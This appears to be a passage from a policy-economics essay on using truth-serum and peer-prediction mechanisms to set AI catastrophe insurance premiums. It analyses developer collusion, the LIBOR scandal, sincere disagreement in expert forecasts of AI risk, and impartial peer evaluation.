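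The Bayesian truth serum also gives unanimous answers a score of zero if everyone forecasts them correctly. Kong and colleagues recount Prelec's proof that no equilibrium gives a respondent a higher expected information score than honesty does, though other equilibria may equal it. This protects against collusion less than it seems to, because total scores under the serum also average zero when the panel is honest.

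To make honesty pay more, the agency would have to give less weight to the prediction score. In the coin-toss example, halving that weight gives honest respondents about 0.08 units each on average. At the $620 million per unit calculated earlier, unanimous silence would cost each developer about $51 million a survey. But it would save each developer $125 million on average, because hiding a warning saves $500 million and a developer has a warning to hide a quarter of the time. The theorems compare only scores, so a scheme can satisfy them and still fail once the premium is included.

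### An experiment with sweets

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested which equilibrium people choose by recruiting 1,988 American online workers for a game about Halloween. They played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the group visited one of two houses, chosen at random, and each player privately received an M&M or a gummy bear. One house gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each player then claimed to have received one sweet or the other, and their pay depended on how the group's claims compared. Players couldn't communicate, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

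Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules. Honesty was an equilibrium under all of them.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative pattern | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false claim pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | About 5% or fewer |
| Both false claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
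| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer either sweet, but they noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common and coordinated on those. The last two rules prevented most unanimous lying but did not make people honest. Under the third, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random. In a separate condition, people who played alone for a flat 90 cents a round were much more truthful, and two-thirds of them reported honestly throughout.

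The experiment was unusually favourable to flat pay. Lehmann points out that players could answer honestly without effort, whereas a real forecaster has to do research, and that the repeated rounds made the rules easy to exploit. Kong and colleagues add that a real organiser would tell players that honesty was an equilibrium, which nobody did here. Even so, strangers who couldn't talk to each other learned to coordinate within about five minutes. Five developers would know each other well, have far more money at stake and probably begin with a shared preference for low estimates. However, 20 rounds of an annual survey would take them 20 years.

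### Outside experts who can't see inside

Trout's main defence is the panel's large majority of independent experts. The calculation for 100 people supports this, but it assumed that the experts had seen the same kind of evidence as the developers. Suppose instead that the experts know only public information, and that each has a 10% chance of reporting a warning whatever the developers have found. A warned developer with four honest rivals then estimates only a 13% chance that a random peer will report a warning. This is far below 60%, so the developer does best by reporting "no warning". Honest experts would therefore affect its incentives in much the same way as silent rivals.

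If the agency corrected the formula for the experts' ignorance, the penalty for lying would almost vanish. An unwarned developer would put the chance of a peer reporting a warning at 11%, only 1.6 percentage points below a warned developer's estimate. Hiding a warning would therefore cost a developer just 0.0005 units, or about $500 at $1 million a unit, compared with $320,000 in the original example. Scoring developers only against each other would restore the full penalty, but the panel would again consist of five firms that can collude.

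Experts can therefore expose a false report only to the extent that they have evidence of the same danger. Evaluators with inside access, such as the METR staff who worked at Anthropic, would be much better peers. The agency could score a developer only against evaluators who had seen that developer's tests, so other developers' reports wouldn't affect its score. Such evaluators are scarce, and they would have to stay independent of the company that gave them access.

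### The prisoner's dilemma

Trout argues that the leave-one-out fee puts developers in a prisoner's dilemma. All five would pay lower fees if they kept quiet together, but each would earn more by reporting honestly, because its report raises only its competitors' fees.

Whether this is right depends on the panel. Suppose five warned developers sit on a panel with 95 honest experts who have comparable evidence. Suppose also that each developer's fee falls by the equivalent of 0.4 units when its four rivals stay silent.

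| What the developer does | Rivals honest | Rivals silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the warning | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Stays silent | 0.36 | 0.77 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer scores higher by being honest whatever its rivals do, although all five would score higher if they all stayed silent (0.77 each) than if they were all honest (0.68 each). But without the experts, a developer with four silent rivals scores −0.28 for reporting its warning and 0.68 for hiding it, and its fee is the same either way, so no developer has a reason to defect. Trout's claim therefore holds only if enough well-informed respondents are honest.

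Repetition weakens it even with those experts. Trout suggests surveying developers every year or so. If the same situation arises every year, developers could stay silent until one of them reports a warning, and then all report honestly for good. The developer that breaks the silence gains about 0.27 units in the first year and loses about 0.09 every year after. At a discount rate of 10%, the future losses are worth about 0.93 units today, so each developer does better to stay silent. Nobody has to propose this arrangement, because a few surveys in which no rival reported a warning could be enough to establish it.

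Developers can punish defection only if they notice it. A leave-one-out fee helps them notice, because a developer whose fee rises unexpectedly can infer that somebody else reported a warning. In a large panel, though, the developer couldn't easily tell whether a rival or an expert had reported it. The agency could make defection harder to detect by keeping individual reports secret and paying scores late.

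Trout also recommends giving the programme an expiry date. In theory, a known final survey breaks up tacit coordination. Nobody can punish a defector after the last survey, so developers will defect in it. That removes the reason to stay silent in the survey before it, and so on back to the first. But governments often renew programmes that are due to expire, so developers might never be sure which survey was the last.

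### Fines and whistleblowers

Trout's other defences are heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. If a pact saves each developer $500 million a year and has a 10% chance of coming to light, the fine must exceed $5 billion for each year of collusion to deter it. A developer worth $20 billion couldn't pay the fine for more than four years of collusion. Fines for collusion also can't prevent an uninformative equilibrium, because no developer has agreed to anything. The agency could instead fine a company for reporting an estimate it didn't believe, but it would need evidence of what the company believed, such as an internal memo with a higher number.

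Whistleblowers could supply that memo. Rewarding evidence of a false report would be more useful than rewarding evidence of a conspiracy, because it would also cover developers that lie alone or coordinate tacitly. A modest reward might not be enough, since someone senior enough to know about the lie probably owns shares in the company and could lose more than the reward by exposing it.

### LIBOR

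For decades, financial markets relied on estimates from a small panel whose members could profit by distorting them. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. For the US dollar rate, described in Competition Policy International's *Why and How Should the Libor Be Reformed?*, 16 banks stated each day the rate at which they could borrow just before 11 a.m. The British Bankers' Association discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the rest. The banks estimated what a loan would cost, and didn't need to have taken one out. Even the dollar market had days in 2012 with no loans of certain lengths, according to *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017).

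Banks' LIBOR answers affected more than $300 trillion of loans and other contracts. A change of one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, changed interest payments by $30 billion a year, although many of those payments cancelled out. In *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, Duffie gives two reasons for banks to distort their answers. Reporting a low rate made a bank look creditworthy in a crisis, and moving LIBOR slightly in the right direction could make its trading positions more profitable.

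FCA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* describes how the bank took its traders' requests into account when it submitted its rates, which is an example of an outside stake. Barclays also colluded explicitly by trying to influence what other banks submitted for EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro. During the financial crisis, it lowered its LIBOR submissions because senior managers were worried about bad press. This practice, known as lowballing, needed no agreement between banks, since each had its own reason not to look weaker than the others. LIBOR's administrators made lowballing worse by publishing every bank's submission immediately. A developer preparing to sell shares would have a similar reason to keep its risk estimate in line with its rivals'.

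Investigators proved the manipulation largely from traders' messages, which they obtained by subpoena. They found that UBS had made more than 1,000 improper submissions on its own. Economists also found signs of manipulation in the data. Coulter and colleagues cite work by Kuo, Skeie and Vickery showing that, at the height of the crisis, LIBOR was lower than other measures of banks' borrowing costs when it should have been higher. The banks' submissions were also suspiciously close together, and a scheme that paid banks for agreeing would have rewarded that closeness.

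After it was fined, Barclays disclosed 13 communications with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's regulator, which suggest that the FSA may have missed earlier clues about lowballing. The fine would have been £85 million without a discount for settling early, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012). By early 2017, total fines across the industry had passed $9 billion. The banks had misreported for years despite the risk of such penalties, perhaps because few people involved expected to be caught.

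Coulter and colleagues proposed a replacement in which LIBOR would depend only on actual loans, and the administrator would fine banks whose loans were out of line with a comparison rate. To help set that rate, the administrator would ask each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others, then draw a threshold at random. A bank that had named a rate at or below the threshold might have to lend to the administrator at the threshold rate. The administrator would repay the loan only if the other bank would have repaid a similar one.

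Suppose a bank's true lending rate is 3%. If it reports 3.2% and the threshold is 3.1%, it misses a profitable loan. If it reports 2.8% and the threshold is 2.9%, it may have to lend at a loss. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium at this stage, whatever the other banks report. Each bank's comparison rate excludes its own answers, so the bank can't use them to reduce its fine.

In a single round, banks can't sustain a pact to misstate these lending rates, because they answer after LIBOR has been set and gain nothing by helping each other. They could still arrange offsetting loans at false rates. If the process repeats, they can also punish a bank that breaks a pact, and Coulter and colleagues accept that collusion then becomes possible at both stages.

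The proposal depends on banks being able to back their answers with money and on everyone soon learning whether a borrower repays. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with benchmarks based on actual transactions, which made the panel unnecessary. An agency pricing AI catastrophe has no transactions that could replace its panel, and a developer couldn't pay for the losses from a rival's catastrophe even if it had promised to cover them.

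## Sincere disagreement about the probability of catastrophe

Even if developers neither lied nor colluded, their estimates of the same risk could differ by a factor of 80 or more. An agency would need to know why the estimates differed before using them to set premiums.

### Why honest estimates differ

Trout's scheme relies on developers having different evidence, such as a warning sign that only one firm has seen. If they started from the same prior, sharing their results would bring them into agreement.

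Firms can also have the same evidence but different priors, and a safety test can't show which prior is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

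Estimates also depend on how a question is worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that the public's estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when a survey used odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that this probably affected experts and experienced forecasters less. Under the truth serum, developers would give both their own probability and a prediction of how others will answer, and the two are easy to confuse. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Institute's expert panel, pointed out that expecting 30% of the panel to choose a scenario is not the same as giving that scenario a 30% probability.

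Finally, estimates depend on what a developer expects competitors and governments to do. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two developers accept both figures and consider no other scenario. One expects its rivals to race and puts the chance of rapid progress at 80%, so its estimate is 8.4%. The other puts that chance at 20%, so its estimate is 3.6%. The agency could remove this difference by specifying the scenario in its question, just as the sample question about Model X specified a plan for safeguards.

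### The same evidence and different reports

Two firms have seen the same test result, and both consider it three times as likely if a danger is real. One started with a prior of 0.1% and the other with 10%. Bayes' rule triples the odds for each:

Sceptical firm: 1/999 × 3 = 3/999, a probability of about 0.3%

Worried firm: 1/9 × 3 = 3/9, a probability of 25%

Neither has private information, but their reports differ more than eighty-fold. The fair premiums for a $100 billion loss are about $300 million and $25 billion.

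Sincere disagreement about the probability of catastrophe violates the truth serum's assumption of a common prior, so honest reporting may no longer maximize a respondent's expected score. Suppose the result is a warning sign that appears in 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that either all developers' models are dangerous or none are. Suppose also that a very large panel is known by everyone to contain equal numbers of sceptical and worried respondents. The table shows how much each respondent expects to gain by reporting "warning" instead of "no warning" if everyone else is honest.

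| Respondent | Belief that the danger is real | Expected gain from reporting "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, has seen the sign | 0.3% | −0.095 |
| Sceptical, has not seen it | 0.08% | −0.098 |
| Worried, has seen the sign | 25% | +0.231 |
| Worried, has not seen it | 8.0% | +0.006 |

Worried respondents forecast more warnings than sceptics do, so sceptics expect warnings to be less common than the average forecast. At $1 million a point, a sceptic who has seen the sign would lose about $95,000 by admitting it, and a worried respondent who hasn't seen it would gain about $6,000 by saying they had. Everyone does best by giving the answer that fits their prior, so the agency would learn who was already worried but not who had seen the sign.

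### The same report and different evidence

Two firms can also report the same estimate after seeing opposite evidence. Suppose the sceptical firm finds a warning sign that appears in 80% of dangerous models and 8% of safe ones. Its estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The worried firm's model passes a different test, which 88% of safe models pass but only 8% of dangerous ones. Its estimate falls from 10% to 1%. Both firms report 1%, so nobody can tell from the reports alone which firm has alarming evidence and which has reassuring evidence.

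Sincere disagreement breaks the serum's assumption that people who give the same answer have the same view of how others will answer. Suppose each firm thinks that the other panel members started with the same prior as it did and that each ran their own test. The sceptical firm thinks its warning was probably a false alarm, so it expects only about 9% of the panel to share its 1% estimate. The worried firm expects most models to pass, so it expects about 87% of the panel to share that estimate.

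### Whether rational people can have different priors

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, which amounts to assuming a common prior.

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have quite different evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

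The proof starts with the situations consistent with the two people's common knowledge. The first person can tell some of these situations apart, but must give the same estimate, q₁, in all of them, or the estimate would not be common knowledge. The event's average probability across those situations is therefore q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Because the two people share a prior, this average is the same for both, so q₁ equals q₂.

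Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that might be biased. Two people consider every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. If they know that each has made a single toss, each can work out the other's result from the other's estimate, and both revise their estimates to 1/2.

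But 2/3 is also the right estimate after three heads and one tail. If the first person had made those four tosses and the second had made only one, their combined evidence would be three heads and two tails, which implies 4/7, or about 57%. An agency that received only the estimates 2/3 and 1/3 couldn't tell which combined figure was right. By Aumann's theorem, the two people would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised estimates, but they would need several rounds and a common prior.

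Aumann acknowledged that the theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He considered this evidence inconclusive because they might suspect each other of systematic errors.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when standard decision theory derives both separately for each person. He also argues that an assumption that rules out open disagreement between rational people will fail to explain important features of the world. Bayes' rule partly supports this position, because it specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start with.

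Hanson (2006) replies that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. A founder who blames a rival's pessimism on temperament should therefore ask whether temperament also explains the founder's own optimism. This argument is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't determine which prior an agency should use. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, criticises Aumann's later defence of common priors as purely formal.

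The dispute affects how much an agency should learn from a high estimate. If everyone had a 1% prior, a firm would report 25% only after seeing evidence 33 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. The other firm would report 0.3% only after seeing reassuring evidence. An agency that treated the two reports as independent evidence would arrive at a probability of about 9%. In the example, however, both firms saw the same moderately alarming result, and applying it once to a 1% prior gives only 2.9%. Aumann likewise held that reconciling estimates makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when their priors simply differ.

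### How much experts disagree about AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion reduces disagreement. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters debated for four months and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been careful Bayesians, but less so if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions that resolve too far in the future for them to be embarrassed by poor accuracy scores. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

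The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that general attitudes to risk explain part of the disagreement, because evidence about AI models has little relevance to nuclear war. The experts were not a random sample, though. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

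The 2023 study was a more intensive attempt to resolve the disagreement. In it, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

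Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap.

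The groups disagreed less over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median of 30% for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. This finding would not help an agency much, because an annual premium depends on when a disaster is likely to happen.

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts. Its survey of May and June 2026 used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by each date listed.

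| By | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the gap between the two scenarios in 2026 is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022. Specifying the scenario might therefore remove a lot of disagreement. But it would not have reconciled the groups in the 2023 study, because they disagreed about what powerful AI would do even though they gave almost the same probability, about 90%, to its arrival by 2100.

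Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed, however, about the smaller AI disaster in the same survey (medians of 62% and 70%), while the public's median was 35%. Disagreement may therefore be less of a problem for the smaller disasters that a government would insure, although similar medians can hide wide differences between individuals. In February 2026, for example, 59 people who were about to attend a conference on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95% even in this like-minded group.

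Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool, and in the other it is an agent that people might be unable to control. Of the experts, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field concludes that better communication should start with those ideas, but worry could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and safety researchers made up 9% of the sample.

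### Methods that allow for different priors

The truth serum does at least reveal when respondents have different priors. A respondent's answer and forecast of other people's answers together imply a prior, so an agency could check whether all respondents have the same one. Lehmann knows of no study that reports such a check, and notes that public datasets from similar surveys often show very different priors.

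Several methods try to avoid assuming a common prior. According to Lehmann, the Peer Truth Serum relaxes the assumption but needs many questions, which suits a teacher grading a class but not an agency. The simple bets described earlier also avoid it, but work only for yes-or-no answers. Another version of the truth serum works with small groups and several possible answers, but it penalises people whose answer is inconsistent with their forecast of everyone else's. It might therefore penalise the engineer who has discovered a broken monitor and sincerely gives a high estimate while expecting others to give low ones.

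Qiu and colleagues took a different approach and proved that a large, varied panel can make up for different priors. In their scheme, some people answer the question and others forecast those answers. If each group has at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + a/δ)

members, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying while the others are honest. Here a is the number of possible answers. I limits how strongly one person's answer can predict another's, and L limits how much people can disagree about the probability that someone will give a particular answer. Both are on a logarithmic scale.

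With two possible answers, I + L = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 people to answer and another 1,300 to forecast. Even assuming I + L = 2 is generous, because L alone is about 2.3 if one person thinks a rival has a 5% chance of answering "over 10%" and another thinks the chance is 50%.

The guarantee is also weak, because a gain of 0.1 is worth $62 million at the $620 million per unit needed in the coin-toss example. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 17,500 people in each group. Smaller groups might be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum.

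Finding representative people would be harder than finding enough of them. The theorem assumes that everyone's prior is an independent draw from the same population, which is unlikely to hold for people who start or join AI companies. Qiu and colleagues found in experiments with language models that the method tended to resist deception better in science and mathematics. They suspect that this is because models disagree less about those subjects. If so, the method may resist deception less well on contested questions such as the risk of catastrophe.

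### What the premium should rest on

The premium depends heavily on how the agency combines honest reports, as it did in the final-century example. The table compares several rules for combining the 0.3% and 25% reports from the firms that saw the same evidence, again for a $100 billion loss.

| Basis for the premium | Probability | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two reports | 12.6% | $12.6 billion |
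| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.1% | $3.1 billion |
| Agency's own 1% prior, updated on the shared evidence | 2.9% | $2.9 billion |

The highest estimates dominate the mean, and one of them could come from an unusual prior rather than a discovery. The median avoids that problem, but it is unstable when a panel splits almost evenly into two camps, which would let whoever chose the panel effectively choose the premium. If 51 members report 0.3% and 50 report 25%, the median gives a premium of $300 million. Replacing one sceptic with a worried expert raises it to $25 billion, whereas a premium based on the mean would rise by only about $245 million.

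The geometric mean of the odds correctly counts shared evidence once. It gives the same result as averaging the two priors to about 1% and then applying the test result. But if each firm had seen a separate, independent warning sign, three times as likely if the danger is real, the agency should count both signs. Counting both would raise a 1% prior to 8.3%, while the geometric mean would still be 3.1%. No average of the final reports can solve this, because the reports don't show how much of the evidence overlaps.

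An agency could instead try to separate evidence from priors by asking each firm for its estimate before and after the test. Both firms' odds tripled, so the agency would learn that the evidence was equally strong for both, and could apply it to its own prior. Asking before the test how likely each result would be in dangerous and safe models would be better still, because the firm wouldn't yet know which answer would lower its premium.

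This seems the best basis for a premium, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. An agency with a prior of 0.1% would arrive at the sceptical firm's $300 million, and one with a prior of 10% at the worried firm's $25 billion. The advantage is that a public body would have to state and defend its prior. Firms may also disagree about how to interpret evidence. In the 2023 study, the questions that would most change the sceptics' minds were mostly different from those that would most change the worried group's, so their disagreement probably went beyond priors.

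Charging a firm more merely because it started out more worried would be unfair. The two firms in the example have the same evidence about the same danger, and the more worried one may well spend more on safety. Charging it 80 times as much would reward companies for choosing optimistic leaders. A higher charge is fair when the extra worry comes from evidence about the firm's own model, such as a broken monitor.

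A leave-one-out fee would create the opposite unfairness. Suppose both firms are on a panel of 20, and the agency charges each the mean of the other 19 estimates of their shared danger. The worried firm's fee excludes its own high estimate, so it pays about $1.3 billion less than the sceptical firm for the same risk.

If regulators used one prior for the whole industry and varied the premium only with the evidence, two firms that had seen the same result would pay the same premium. Of the two firms that each reported 1%, the one with the alarming result would pay about $9.2 billion and the one with the reassuring result about $92 million, starting from a 1% prior.

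## Developers judging each other's risk

A leave-one-out fee ignores a developer's own report and depends partly on its competitors' reports. Competitors are among the few who have built similar models, so they know which test results should worry an expert. Researchers also move between companies. For example, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. But a competitor may know little about the particular model it has to judge, and may gain by judging it harshly.

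### What rivals know

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested only publicly available models, and OpenAI accessed Anthropic's through a public API. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's best at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but did less well than two of OpenAI's models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, but that three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, for example by explaining how to make drugs.

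Neither company seems to have used the exercise to attack the other. However, no fee depended on the results, and each company knew the other was about to publish too.

The exercise also showed how hard it is to judge a rival fairly. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which people had found weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so it may have missed different weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude and o3 performed about equally well only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. OpenAI warned that unequal access and familiarity made exact comparisons difficult, and it did not try to estimate how likely the bad behaviour was in the real world, which an agency setting premiums would need to know. OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the results came out.

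Trout's fee applies to the next training run, about which competitors know even less. They may not know that a model exists, as with Anthropic's Model 2. A researcher who has just changed employers knows more, but much of that knowledge is confidential, and it soon goes out of date. Paying companies for accurate estimates of their rivals would also encourage them to get secrets out of new recruits.

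### The incentive to exaggerate

Suppose there are five developers, and each pays a fee equal to a $100 billion loss multiplied by the mean of the other four's estimates of its risk. If one developer adds a percentage point to its estimate of a rival, the rival's fee rises by

$100 billion × 0.01 ÷ 4 = $250 million

Trout expects collusion to break down because developers want to raise their competitors' fees, but the same motive would lead a developer to invent risks, and its own fee would stay the same. If the fee were based on the mean of the reports, a developer that believed a rival's risk was 1% but reported 100% would add almost $25 billion to the rival's fee, more than the entire value of a $20 billion company.

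A developer's gain from exaggerating a rival's risk depends on how closely the two compete. If it gains 10 cents for every dollar the rival loses, each percentage point of exaggeration is worth $25 million. In the worked example of the 2005 peer prediction method, a false warning lowers the developer's score by 0.32 units, so the agency would have to pay about $80 million per unit to outweigh that gain. In the rare-danger example, a false warning lowers the score by only 0.005 units, so the agency would have to pay $5 billion per unit.

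Using the median limits how far one exaggerator can move the combined estimate. In the table, four rivals honestly estimate a developer's risk at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The median of four estimates is the midpoint of the middle two, which here is 1.25%.

| What the rivals report | Fee under the mean | Fee under the median |
|---|---|---|
| All four are honest | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| The 2% rival reports 50% | $13.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
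| The 0.5% rival reports 50% | $13.6 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Both of these rivals report 50% | $25.6 billion | $25.75 billion |
| The 1.5% and 2% rivals report zero | $375 million | $250 million |

With only four estimates, two exaggerators can distort the median. The agency could use the lower of the two middle estimates, which would reduce the fee in the fourth row to $1.5 billion. But then the two lenient rivals in the last row would reduce the fee to zero.

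A median also leaves competitors with a motive to exaggerate. It works when people want the result to be close to their own view, but a competitor wants its rival's fee to be as high as possible, and a higher report never lowers that fee. Adding 95 independent experts would make the median hard for the developers to move, so the agency would also learn almost nothing from the developers' reports.

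Developers can keep exaggerating each other's risk indefinitely. If all five add a percentage point to every estimate, each pays an extra $1 billion. A developer that goes back to honest estimates still pays the extra $1 billion, while each of its competitors pays $250 million less.

Mutual leniency can last, just as agreements to report low can. If every developer halves an honest estimate of 1% for each rival's risk, each saves $500 million a year in fees. A developer that goes back to reporting honestly adds $125 million to each rival's fee, or $500 million in total. If it gains 10 cents for each dollar added to its rivals' fees, it makes $50 million that year but risks losing its own $500 million saving every year afterwards.

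Developers might also be lenient towards one rival and harsh towards another. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, so they would have a reason to underestimate its risk that doesn't apply to OpenAI's.

### Impartial evaluation

Economists call a rule impartial if nobody's report can affect their own reward. A leave-one-out fee is impartial, at least until the agency adds a payment for honesty.

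In 2008, Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman studied how partners can divide a dollar according to their contributions when each partner reports only the relative contributions of the others. They wanted an impartial rule, meaning that no partner's report affects their own share. The rule also had to pay out the whole dollar and follow the reports whenever they are consistent with each other. They found such a rule for four or more partners and proved that none exists for three.

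An example shows why three is too few. Ann says that Bob contributed twice as much as Carol, Bob says that Carol contributed twice as much as Ann, and Carol says that Ann contributed twice as much as Bob. Ann's share can depend only on what Bob and Carol say. Their reports put the contributions of Ann, Bob and Carol in the ratio 2:1:4, so Ann gets 2/7 of the dollar. By the same reasoning, Bob and Carol get 2/7 each, which leaves 1/7 that the rule can't give to anyone.

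Catastrophe fees avoid this problem because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. But an agency might also want to do something like give an award to the safest developer. In 2013, Ron Holzman and Moulin studied groups that award a prize to one of their own members, with each member nominating one other. They proved that no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a member nominated by everyone else wins.

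Holzman and Moulin also designed impartial rules that work reasonably well. One divides the members into districts of at least three. A person nominated by a majority of their own district becomes a local winner, and the prize goes to the local winner with the most nominations from other districts. If there are no local winners, the prize goes to a person chosen in advance. Five developers would be too few to form two districts.

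The theory of impartial prizes assumes that people care only about whether they win, and not about who wins if they don't. Such people gain nothing by lying under an impartial rule, so even a small reward should make them report honestly. But a developer also cares what its competitors pay, and although an impartial rule stops its reports from affecting its own fee, they can still affect its competitors' fees. The agency can prevent that only by ignoring what competitors say about each other.

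### An experiment with Indian entrepreneurs

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested a truth serum on people judging their neighbours. They recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in the Indian city of Amravati and sorted them into 274 groups of about five near neighbours. The members of each group ranked themselves and each other on income, profits and assets. A lottery then gave a third of the participants a $100 grant each, more than most of them earned in monthly profit.

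The researchers told half the groups that the person ranked highest on each question would get extra lottery tickets. Separately, they told half the groups that honest answers would earn about 100 rupees more on average, or two-thirds of a day's wage. They calculated these payments with a version of Witkowski and Parkes' small-group serum, but did not explain the formula.

Before the researchers mentioned the extra tickets, participants predicted well which of their neighbours would gain most from a grant. On average, a grant returned 9.4% of its value a month, but for people whose neighbours ranked them in the top third it returned 24% to 30%. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in one comparison. In the corrected figures for profits, measured characteristics such as education and business size predicted returns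 about as well as the neighbours did, and the two together did better than either alone. This supports combining peers' predictions with direct measurement.

People ranked each other less accurately when their rankings could affect who won. Hussam and colleagues compared the rankings with what each person had earlier reported about their own finances, and found that the extra tickets made individual rankings 34% less accurate. Averaging the rankings within a group only reduced the loss to 30%.

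Payment corrected roughly three-quarters of this, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Without extra tickets or payment, each additional percentile in the average ranking went with an increase of 0.24 percentiles in actual income, profits or assets. The extra tickets lowered that figure to 0.13, and adding payment raised it to about 0.22. Payment worked best when the rankings were private, more than doubling their accuracy.

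The evidence on favouritism is weaker. On a five-place scale, people who answered in private without payment ranked family members 0.39 places and close friends 0.20 places higher than others. With payment, these differences were about 0.26 and 0.05, but neither reduction was significant at the 5% level. In VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (2019), the researchers wrote that payment "virtually eliminated" the temptation to lie for a favourite, which is more than these figures support. Favouritism towards family was also no stronger in groups with extra tickets than in those without, so it can't fully explain why accuracy fell. Hussam and colleagues suggest that some people may have tried to direct the grants to poorer neighbours.

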